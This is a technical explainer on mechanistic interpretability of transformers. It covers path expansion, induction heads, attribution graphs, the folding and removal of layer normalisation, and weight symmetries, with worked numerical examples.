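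$$W_E = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_U = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The text is "A B", and at the second position the head puts a weight of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. In the ordinary calculation, the stream starts at $(0, 1)$, the embedding of B. The head adds $0.75 \times (2, 0)$ from A and nothing from B, which makes $(1.5, 1)$, and $W_U$ turns this into logits of 1.5, 2 and 0.5 for A, B and C. In the expanded calculation, the direct path gives $(0, 2, -1)$ and the head gives $(1.5, 0, 1.5)$. These add up to the same logits, but the expanded calculation also shows that C's logit of 0.5 is the sum of 1.5 from the head and $-1$ from the direct path.

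The attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ also depend on the tokens, through a softmax, so the logits are not yet a linear function of the text. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice on the same text, recording every attention pattern on the first run and reusing those patterns on the second. The output is unchanged, but the $A^h_{ij}$ are now constants, so each logit is a weighted sum of the input tokens. This is called freezing the attention patterns, and it lets researchers study what information a head moves without first explaining why it attends where it does. The frozen model is guaranteed to match the original only on the text that supplied the patterns, because changing a single word could alter all of them.

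### Skip-trigrams and their errors

After the expansion, each head in a one-layer model can be described by two tables whose rows and columns are tokens. The first, $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$, gives the attention score between each possible current token and each possible earlier token. The second, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, gives how much each earlier token, once attended to, raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. Together, the tables link an earlier token, the current token and the next one, a triple that Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram because any amount of text can lie between the first two tokens.

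One large entry in the tables was the skip-trigram "Israel", then "K", then "nes", which makes sense because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Other large entries came from quirks of the tokeniser. The name "Ralph" is often one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads at "R" attended back to an earlier " Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph".

Most heads mainly copied, making the tokens they attended to more likely to appear next. To detect copying automatically, the team computed the eigenvalues of each head's output table. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied to a significant degree, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they read the tables.

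The measure isn't conclusive. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet its second token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying "on average".

The tables also explained a type of mistake. If one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". This follows from the way a head stores a skip-trigram. Its effect on an earlier token $a$, current token $b$ and next token $c$ has roughly the form

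$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c),$$

where $f_1$ is how strongly $b$ attends to $a$, and $f_2$ is how much $a$ raises $c$. Suppose "in" attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 and "at" does so with weight 0.4, and "keep" raises "mind" by 3 and "bay" by 2.

| | Effect on "mind" | Effect on "bay" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After "keep … in" | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| After "keep … at" | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |

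The ratio of the two columns is 3 to 2 in both rows, and it would be the same in both whatever numbers were chosen. A second head could correct the error, but it would then have less capacity for other things. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors, which they called bugs, though the tradeoff probably benefits the model overall. They did not measure how much the errors reduced accuracy.

Path expansion is exact, but a list of skip-trigrams simplifies it. The weight that "in" puts on "keep" depends on the other tokens in the text, because the softmax normalizes over all of them. An entry can also be close to zero because another head already has the same effect, so a reader can't safely interpret one head's table on its own.

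### Two layers and the induction head

In a two-layer model, the heads of the second layer read a stream that the first layer has already changed. Each second-layer head computes its queries, keys and values from that stream, so a first-layer head can affect any of the three. Elhage and colleagues call these cases Q-, K- and V-composition.

V-composition adds a new kind of path to the logits. If head $h_1$ moves something from one position to a second, and $h_2$ moves it on to a third, the pair contributes the term

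$$\left( A^{h_2} A^{h_1} \right) \otimes \left( W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E \right).$$

This has the same form as a single head's term, with its own attention pattern $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$, so the paper calls the pair a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that fetches information from two tokens back.

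Q- and K-composition change where the second head attends, so their effects pass through its softmax and can't be written as extra terms in the logits. But we can write the attention score before the softmax as a sum. The residual stream after the first layer is a sum of 13 parts, the embedding and 12 head outputs. The score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ uses the stream twice, so it splits into $13 \times 13 = 169$ terms. One uses only the embeddings, 12 involve Q-composition alone, 12 involve K-composition alone, and 144 involve both.

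In the 2021 models, K-composition produced what the paper calls induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose the text is "Maria Lopez waved. Maria" and each word is one token. At every position, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies information about it. The stream at "Lopez" therefore contains a record that the previous token was "Maria". In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the final "Maria" and its keys from the records of previous tokens. The query matches the key at "Lopez", so the head attends there. Its OV circuit copies that token, which raises the logit of "Lopez". If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

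The matching step corresponds to a single one of the 169 terms. If $h_1$ attends entirely to the previous token, that term is

$$t_i^\top \left( W_E^\top W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E \right) t_{j-1}.$$

The table in brackets compares the current token with the token just before position $j$. For induction, its entries should be large where the two tokens are the same, and the head's output table should copy the attended token. Both tables should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, and Elhage and colleagues found this in every induction head in their model. The heads also attended to the right places in a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where learned patterns of which words usually go together could not help.

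A one-layer model can copy an earlier word only where that word seems plausible, while an induction head uses what followed the current word the last time it appeared. An attention pattern can also mislead when viewed alone. The second-layer head's pattern shows that it attended to "Lopez", but not that a first-layer head made the match possible.

### The number of paths

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the token-to-token table $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ has about 2.5 billion entries. Storing it as the product of a 50,257-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-50,257 matrix takes about 6.4 million numbers. One layer of 12 heads has 24 such tables, 12 for scores and 12 for outputs, with over 60 billion entries in all. Elhage and colleagues say they understand their one-layer model the way someone might understand a giant linear regression or a large database. The procedure is no longer mysterious, but the tables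 contain too much to hold in one's head without some way of summarising them.

The number of paths is a separate problem. At each layer, a path to the logits either stays in the residual stream or goes through one of that layer's heads. With 12 heads per layer, a path has 13 options at each layer, so a model with $L$ layers has $13^L$ paths.

| Heads on the path | Paths in two layers | Paths in twelve layers |
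| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (direct) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 144 |
| 2 | 144 | 9,504 |
| 3 | – | 380,160 |
| 4 to 10 | – | 5.5 trillion |
| 11 or 12 | – | 17.8 trillion |
| Total | 169 | 23.3 trillion |

These counts are for a twelve-layer model without MLPs, and they leave out the expansion of the attention scores. About three-quarters of the paths go through at least 11 heads. Most of them may have no noticeable effect, but nobody could check them one at a time.

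To compute the copying measure, a program can replace the large table $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ with $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues but is only 64 by 64.

To handle the large number of paths, Elhage and colleagues devised an algorithm that measures all paths of a given length together. It first runs the model normally and saves the attention patterns. The second run reuses these patterns but saves each head's output instead of adding it to the residual stream, so only the direct path reaches the logits. The saved outputs are computed from the embeddings alone, so they contain only paths through one head.

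The third run adds the saved outputs to the stream instead of fresh ones, so the logits include the single-head paths. The second-layer heads now read a stream that includes the first layer's output. The program saves their new outputs and adds them in the fourth run, which brings in the two-head paths. Each further run allows one more head on a path, so a twelve-layer model needs 14 runs to cover all 23.3 trillion paths. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much the newly added paths help.

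In the two-layer model, single-head paths through the second layer mattered more than those through the first. Adding the 144 two-head paths reduced the loss only slightly, but this doesn't show how much the layers interact overall. The algorithm freezes the attention patterns, so it detects only V-composition. Induction heads depend on K-composition, which acts through those patterns.

### A shortcut that changed the answer

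To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues needed a number for the strength of composition between a first-layer head and a second-layer head. For K-composition they used

$$\frac{\left\| W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \right\|_F}{\left\| W_{QK}^{h_2} \right\|_F \left\| W_{OV}^{h_1} \right\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, and subtracted the value expected from random matrices. If the second head ignores the directions in which the first one writes, the top of the fraction is zero. The matrix there is the product $W_Q^\top W_K W_O W_V$, which is as wide as the stream. This was the calculation that their software got wrong, by moving a factor from one end of the product to the other as if it were computing eigenvalues. A tiny case shows how the norm can change:

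$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

All the eigenvalues of $AB$ and $BA$ are zero, but the norm of $AB$ is 0 and the norm of $BA$ is 1.

The published diagram showed a very simple structure. The first-layer head that attends to the previous token fed several second-layer heads through K-composition, and there was little other composition. The corrected diagram keeps those connections and adds more, including connections to two of the induction heads from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

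In his note on the correction, Olah explains that the faulty formula had measured something close to what an induction head does. It responded when an induction head built its query from the same part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote to, and it filtered out other kinds of composition. The error therefore made the mechanism the team had found look like almost the only one in the model. The correction overturns the claim that the model had hardly any other composition, but it doesn't affect the account of how induction heads work, because the tests on random sequences did not use this formula.

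### Tracing paths in full models

Full-sized transformers have MLP layers, and these block the expansion. In a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer, the inputs to the neurons still split into paths:

$$W_{\text{in}} W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} \left( W_{\text{in}} W_{OV}^h W_E \right) t_j.$$

The neurons' outputs also connect linearly to the logits, through $W_U W_{\text{out}}$. But the activation function comes between each neuron's input and output, and applying it to a sum does not give the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness of their work.

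Paths still exist in such a network if we treat each MLP layer as a single step. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for a small transformer with two attention layers and two MLP layers. The first attention layer can read only from the embedding, the first MLP layer from two sources, the next two layers from three and four, and the final linear layer from five, which makes 15 connections. Each of the four algorithms the model can learn turned out to rely on a sparse subset of them. Deep networks also have far fewer connections than paths. GPT-2 small, counted this way, has 325 connections and 16.8 million paths.

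In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLP layers with imitations whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation for one prompt at a time, as in the 2021 work, and add correction terms so that the output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's. The input to each feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and correction terms. They draw these contributions as the edges of an "attribution graph".

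An edge from one feature to another is the sum of all the linear paths between them, whether they go through attention heads or stay in the stream. The program computes this sum with the efficient chain of steps instead of listing the paths. It starts at the later feature and works backwards through the frozen network one layer at a time, which gives every edge into that feature in one pass.

In one example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main routes, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features for producing that word's first letter. "National" has little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because it mostly affects attention patterns. The graph leaves out those effects because it traces the information that attention heads move without explaining why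 they move it. For example, it would show what an induction head copied but not how the head found it.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes but loses a fifth of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Building a graph now takes little computing time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that, once the imitations exist, it takes seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. To save memory, the procedure keeps only the 7,500 most influential features, then prunes to the nodes that carry 80% of the total influence and the edges that carry 98%. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that take images as well as text. Human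 experts still have to turn each graph into a final circuit, so people's time is now a larger obstacle than computing time.

Direct logit attribution takes less compute and considers only the direct path from each component to the logits. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) tested it on transformers that take in data points and write a formula to fit them. The circuits found by this method were consistently larger than those found by swapping activations and observing the output, and there was no principled cutoff for which components to include. A component can have a large direct effect that other components cancel, or a small one that matters because later layers build on it.

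There is also evidence that part of a model's output needs only a fraction of the network. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) search for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates the full model on an input. In a variety of language models, a small subgraph made up mostly of nodes in early layers could reproduce the top of the output distribution, the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability. This makes pruning more reasonable, but the small subgraph only approximates the model, so it isn't an equivalent description.

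### Expansions that go through the nonlinear steps

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends the expansion to nonlinear layers without replacing them. It uses a generalisation of the Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a point by its value, slope and higher derivatives there. The simplest version writes a layer's output on a sum, $\gamma(a + b)$, as a weighted average of its outputs on the parts, $w_1 \gamma(a) + w_2 \gamma(b)$, plus a remainder. If $\gamma$ squares its input, $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and both weights are one half, the true output is 9, the average is 2.5 and the remainder is 6.5. Higher-order versions also include the derivatives.

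Applying this expansion to every block of a network with $L$ blocks gives $2^L$ paths plus a remainder. The equation is always exact only because the remainder contains everything the paths miss, and the remainder does not necessarily shrink as the order rises. Chen and colleagues therefore say the method rewrites the network rather than approximating it. For several GPT models, they found that some of these expansions gave logits pointing in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with average cosine similarities close to 1 over 100 sentences.

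The method needs no input text, so it can produce tables of token sequences directly from the weights of much larger models than those of 2021. In OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, one MLP path promotes the ending "-ing" after the current token, and some first-layer heads promote phrases such as "into account". Removing a component always lowered the logits it was supposed to raise. But for four of the attention heads, the drop ranged from 0.157 down to 0.0001, so there is very little evidence for some of these roles.

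Training Llama-2-7B for chat reduced its score on a standard toxicity test from 21.25 to 0, but the probability that the extracted bigrams gave to toxic word pairs fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. With the most provocative prompts, the chat model still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. This fits the view that the chat training hid the toxic associations without removing them, although the bigram figure depends on a fixed list of words and covers only paths that don't go through attention.

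Another method avoids a remainder by describing how the output changes between two inputs. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) move in a straight line from a baseline, such as an input of all zeros, to the real input. At each point on the line, they multiply the derivatives along each path through the network, then add up these products over the whole line. The contributions of all the paths sum exactly to the change in the output.

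One of their toy networks computes $a + b - ab$. If a hidden unit $c$ supplies the product $ab$ and the baseline is zero, the four paths contribute as follows:

$$C_{a \to d} = a, \qquad C_{b \to d} = b, \qquad C_{a \to c \to d} = C_{b \to c \to d} = -\tfrac{1}{2}ab.$$

With $a = -1$ and $b = 2$, the input $a$ contributes $-1$ directly and $+1$ through $c$. These two effects cancel, so a method that scores whole units would give $a$ a score of zero even though it contributes along both paths.

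Liu and colleagues found the same thing in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. One neuron was active on images of a 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3", because its 16,384 paths to the output included many strong ones, and the positive and negative paths nearly cancelled. They also wrote a search program that finds the strongest paths without listing the rest. It ran on a laptop for a network with about $10^{28}$ paths, and in their tests the running time grew in proportion to the number of paths requested.

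So far they have tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, not on language models. The contributions also depend on the choice of baseline and describe particular inputs or averages over a dataset, whereas the 2021 tables hold for any text.

The softmax that turns logits into probabilities causes a similar difficulty, because contributions that add up in the logits don't add up in the probabilities. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides a token's probability exactly among the layers. It follows the output as the stream moves from its value after one layer to its value after the next, and credits the change in probability to the later layer. Unlike path expansion, it doesn't separate the routes by which a layer affects the output.

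### Large weights with little use

All of these methods can divide an output into terms, but the terms are useful only if a person can understand them separately, as Elhage and colleagues claimed was possible for their one-layer model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* tests this on a one-layer transformer that has an MLP layer. The model has no normalisation, so nothing rescales its paths. The researchers replaced the MLP layer with an imitation, added a correction for its errors, and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. This increased the number of parameters from 2.9 million to about 331 million.

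The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". When the researchers separated the prediction into the direct path, the attention path and the MLP path, none ranked "E" first. The top token was " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. The sum correctly ranked "E" first because all three paths gave it a fairly high score, so reading any one path separately would be misleading.

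Individual weights can be misleading too. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the logits raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It exists because the model's connections must all fit through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide, so creating useful connections also creates unwanted ones, called interference weights.

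They estimated each weight's importance by how much removing it would change the output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. For the weights from "IN" to the logits, the median size was about a third of the largest, but the median effect was one ten-thousandth of the largest. Size is therefore a poor guide to importance here, which is a problem for the 2021 practice of searching the tables for large entries. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also among the most helpful.

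Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the most effective and helpful weights in the expanded model still outnumbered the original transformer's parameters.

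## Changing the weights without changing the output

GPT-2 has biases and layer normalisation throughout, but the path equations leave out both. Elhage and colleagues ignored them because moving the biases and nearly all of the normalisation into neighbouring weights doesn't change what the network computes. Researchers call this folding and usually do it before any other analysis, since it leaves fewer kinds of operation to follow.

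A bias is a weight on an input that always equals 1. Instead of computing $Wx + b$, a program can append a 1 to $x$ and add $b$ to $W$ as an extra column:

$$Wx + b = \begin{bmatrix} W & b \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Inside a head, multiplying out the queries and keys with their biases gives four terms:

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q) \cdot (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top W_K x_j + b_Q \cdot b_K.$$

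*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) combines all four terms into one enlarged QK matrix with an extra row and column. The expansion also shows that all 9,216 of GPT-2's key biases could be zero without affecting the output, which is hard to see in the code. The key biases occur only in the second and fourth terms, which are the same for every position $j$, and adding the same amount to all of a position's scores does not change the softmax. The query biases do matter, because the third term lets a head favour certain source tokens whatever the attending token is.

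A head's value bias adds the same vector to the layer's output at every position of every text. The head's attention weights add up to 1, so the weighted average of its values includes the bias unchanged, and $W_O$ maps that bias to a fixed vector. One output bias for the whole layer can therefore replace the value biases of all 12 heads.

### Folding layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the stream's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies the learned gains $\gamma$ and biases $\beta$. A linear map always follows. If $D_\gamma$ is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal, and $C$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean, then

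$$W\left(\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta\right) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(W D_\gamma C)\, z + (W\beta + b).$$

The matrix $W D_\gamma C$ and the vector $W\beta + b$ don't depend on the input, so a program can compute them once and store them in place of $W$ and $b$. Only the division by $\sigma$ has to happen while the network runs.

Here is a case with two coordinates. Let the stream be $z = (5, 1)$, with $\gamma = (2, 3)$, $\beta = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 0)$ and

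$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised vector is $(1, -1)$. The gains and bias turn it into $(3, -3)$, and $W$ turns that into $(0, -6)$. To fold the normalisation, we compute

$$W D_\gamma C = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 0 & 6 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ -3 & 3 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W\beta + b = (1, 0).$$

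The new matrix takes $(5, 1)$ to $(-2, -12)$. Dividing by 2 gives $(-1, -6)$, and adding the new bias gives $(0, -6)$ again. (With two coordinates the normalised vector is always $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, unless the two are equal, so this example exaggerates how much information normalisation removes. With 768 it removes only the mean and the overall length.)

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of a library that interpretability researchers use to load open models, makes these changes automatically.

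| Option | What it does to the weights | Why the predictions stay the same | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `fold_ln` | Moves gains and biases of the normalisation into the next matrices | The next step is linear | On |
| `center_writing_weights` | Removes the mean from every vector that the network adds to the stream | Every layer subtracts that mean before using the stream | On |
| `center_unembed` | Removes from $W_U$ whatever it adds equally to all logits | The final softmax ignores it | On |
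| `fold_value_biases` | Collects each layer's value biases into one output bias | Attention weights add up to 1 | On |
| `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` | Chooses new query, key, value and output matrices for each head | $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ don't change | Off |

Centring the unembedding changes the logits but not the probabilities, so the processed network is equivalent to the original only if we treat the probabilities as its output. TransformerLens centres it so that a component that only raises every logit by the same amount no longer looks important. Models with RMSNorm need less processing because RMSNorm doesn't subtract a mean or add a bias.

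After folding, the size of a weight is a better guide to its effect. In the original GPT-2, a large entry in $W_{\text{in}}$ might multiply a coordinate that the gain has already shrunk almost to zero, and you couldn't tell from $W_{\text{in}}$ alone. But folding uses more memory, because the embedding and unembedding need different changes and can no longer share one table. The second table adds 38.6 million numbers to a network of 124 million.

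### The scale that remains

The number $\sigma$ depends on all 768 coordinates of the stream, so every earlier component influences it. All paths into a layer share the same $\sigma$ at any one position, so we can compare their sizes there. But a head that writes the same vector at two positions can change the logits by different amounts, because the rest of the stream may be larger at one of them.

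Attribution methods usually avoid the problem by freezing $\sigma$ at the value it had on a particular text. The frozen contributions add up to the right total, but a single contribution can differ a lot from the effect of removing the component. Suppose a model has a stream of two numbers, its final step is RMSNorm, and its logits are the normalised stream. With a stream of $(7, 1)$, the root mean square $\sigma$ is 5 and the logits are 1.4 and 0.2. If one head supplied $(6, 0)$ of that stream, then with $\sigma$ frozen at 5 it adds 1.2 to the first logit and nothing to the second. If we remove the head, the stream becomes $(1, 1)$, $\sigma$ falls to 1, and both logits become 1. The head therefore raised the first logit by only 0.4, and it lowered the second by 0.8 even though it wrote nothing to the second coordinate of the stream.

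The error is large in practice too. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the frozen contribution of each attention head in GPT-2 small with the effect of actually removing it, using 1,000 texts. The average error was 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

Elhage and colleagues expected that one could train transformers with batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Its scale is constant once training ends, so it can be merged completely into the neighbouring weights. But batch normalisation performs worse in language models, according to Baroni and colleagues, so anyone who wants a network without layer normalisation's division has to remove it after training.

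### Removing normalisation from a trained model

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, found that replacing the scale $\sigma$ everywhere at once with its average permanently broke GPT-2, even though $\sigma$ varies little except at the first token and at markers that separate texts. The loss either overflowed or stayed well above 20, while giving all 50,257 tokens the same probability would produce a loss of about 10.8.

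Heimersheim therefore replaced one normalisation layer at a time and trained the network a little further after each replacement. He treated the input to the queries and keys separately from the input to the values, which was more sensitive, and gave the first token a separate constant until near the end. The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The resulting version of GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation.

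Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The early procedure failed on the larger models, so they added a penalty during training that keeps $\sigma$ similar at all positions. The table gives losses on OpenWebText and on part of the Pile, a more varied collection.

| Model | OpenWebText: original | Further trained, normalised | Further trained, no normalisation | Filtered Pile: original | Further trained, normalised | Further trained, no normalisation |
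| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, the models without normalisation do better than the originals, but only because their extra training used OpenWebText. The fair comparison is with the models that had the same training but kept their normalisation. The models without normalisation do worse than these by 0.01 to 0.07, and longer training didn't close the gap.

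These averages exclude results on the unfiltered Pile, where GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The medians were 1.09 and 1.01, so a tiny number of texts produced nearly all of the difference. The filter had removed texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters.

A constant scale helps one common interpretability method but not another. It makes a head's frozen contribution to a logit exactly equal to the effect of removing the head, so the 49% error falls to zero. The other method, attribution patching, uses derivatives to estimate what would happen if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation in another. Baroni and colleagues found no improvement in its estimates on 480 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind, although many researchers had blamed layer normalisation for its errors.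 Other nonlinear steps presumably cause most of those errors.

The new networks also differ somewhat internally. In GPT-2 Medium, the stream at the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, far above that at other positions, but without normalisation it stays between about 300 and 500. The new models are also overconfident. Baroni and colleagues traced part of this to three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer, whose outputs are large but affect all logits almost equally. Such a neuron can barely change the probabilities directly, but it can increase $\sigma$, which shrinks all the logits and makes the prediction less certain, much as the head in the example lowered a logit it never wrote to. With a constant scale, replacing these neurons' activations with their averages has no effect on the loss.

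These models are closely related to GPT-2, but findings don't automatically transfer between them and GPT-2. Heimersheim responds that fully understanding any capable language model would already be a success, even if production models keep their normalisation.

The newer method in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) turns off the chosen layers together instead of one by one. It blends each normalisation with a fixed scaling and slowly reduces the normalisation's share to zero. With only the final normalisation kept, GPT-2 Small reached a loss of 3.058 on OpenWebText, a little better than the 3.080 of Baroni and colleagues, while GPT-2 XL reached 2.514, a little worse than their 2.505. The paper also explains why the final normalisation is hard to remove. Once a model gives the right token the highest logit, it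 can reduce its loss by making all its logits larger. The final normalisation prevents the model from doing this simply by lengthening the stream, so removing it may contribute to the overconfidence that Baroni and colleagues saw.

Replacing the internal normalisation in a 30-million-parameter model with fixed scalings made it generate text 10–14% faster, and folding those scalings into the next matrices raised the gain to 15–18%. The test used one GPU and a very small model, so the figures may not carry over to large models.

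### Rotating the residual stream

Folding removes operations from the description. The weights also contain arbitrary choices of coordinates, which we can change without removing anything. Let $R$ be a rotation of the 768-dimensional stream, so that $R^\top R$ is the identity. Replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream with $RW$, and every matrix $W$ that reads from it with $WR^\top$. The stream is now $Rx$ wherever it used to be $x$, and each layer still receives

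$$(WR^\top)(Rx) = Wx.$$

A rotation preserves lengths, so the remaining scale $\sigma$ also stays the same. The gains and the centring must be folded first, because both act on particular coordinates, which the rotation would mix.

Rotating the axes of the residual stream can change every stored weight without changing the logits. A statement such as "coordinate 212 of the stream is large on French text" therefore depends on the choice of axes, and would be false in a rotated copy of the same network. Rotation preserves angles and lengths, so if French and German texts move the stream in directions 30 degrees apart, they do so in every rotated copy.

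*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) borrows a term from physics, where a gauge is an arbitrary choice in the description that has no physical effect. For a stream of width $d$, the paper counts $\tfrac12(d-1)(d-2)$ independent rotations that leave the output unchanged, which is 293,761 for GPT-2 small.

Removing normalisation makes a network easier to analyse, but it also enlarges this freedom. The division by $\sigma$ is the only reason that $R$ has to preserve lengths. In the models of Baroni and colleagues, any invertible matrix $S$ could replace $R$, with $S^{-1}$ in the matrices that read from the stream. $S$ has $768^2 = 589{,}824$ entries to choose, and the angles between stream vectors become arbitrary too.

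### Free choices inside a head

A head has arbitrary coordinates of its own. Insert an invertible 64-by-64 matrix $M$ after the queries and its inverse, transposed, after the keys:

$$(M W_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K = W_{QK}.$$

A second invertible matrix $N$ fits between values and outputs, because $(W_O N^{-1})(N W_V) = W_O W_V = W_{OV}$. Here is a head of width two:

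$$W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The new matrices are

$$M W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M^{-\top} W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 \end{bmatrix},$$

and both pairs give the same $W_{QK}$, which here equals the original $W_K$. The zero in the lower left of $W_K$ became $-2$, and nothing about the head's behaviour changed. Single entries of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ therefore have no meaning by themselves, whereas $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ stay fixed for a given choice of axes in the stream.

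$M$ and $N$ have 4,096 entries each, so each head has 8,192 free numbers. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 1,179,648 in total, about 4% of the model's attention weights. A head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ contain 98,304 numbers, of which 4,096 are free, so 94,208 numbers are enough to specify $W_{QK}$.

In nearly all cases, an attention layer's outputs determine each head's $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that if two attention layers give the same output on every input, they have the same number of heads, and their weights differ only in the order of the heads and in matrices like $M$ and $N$. The theorem requires all the weight matrices to have full rank and no two heads to have the same $W_{QK}$, which is true of almost any set of weights. It takes the layer's input coordinates as given, so it doesn't cover the rotation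 of the whole stream, which is an additional way to change the weights without changing the output.

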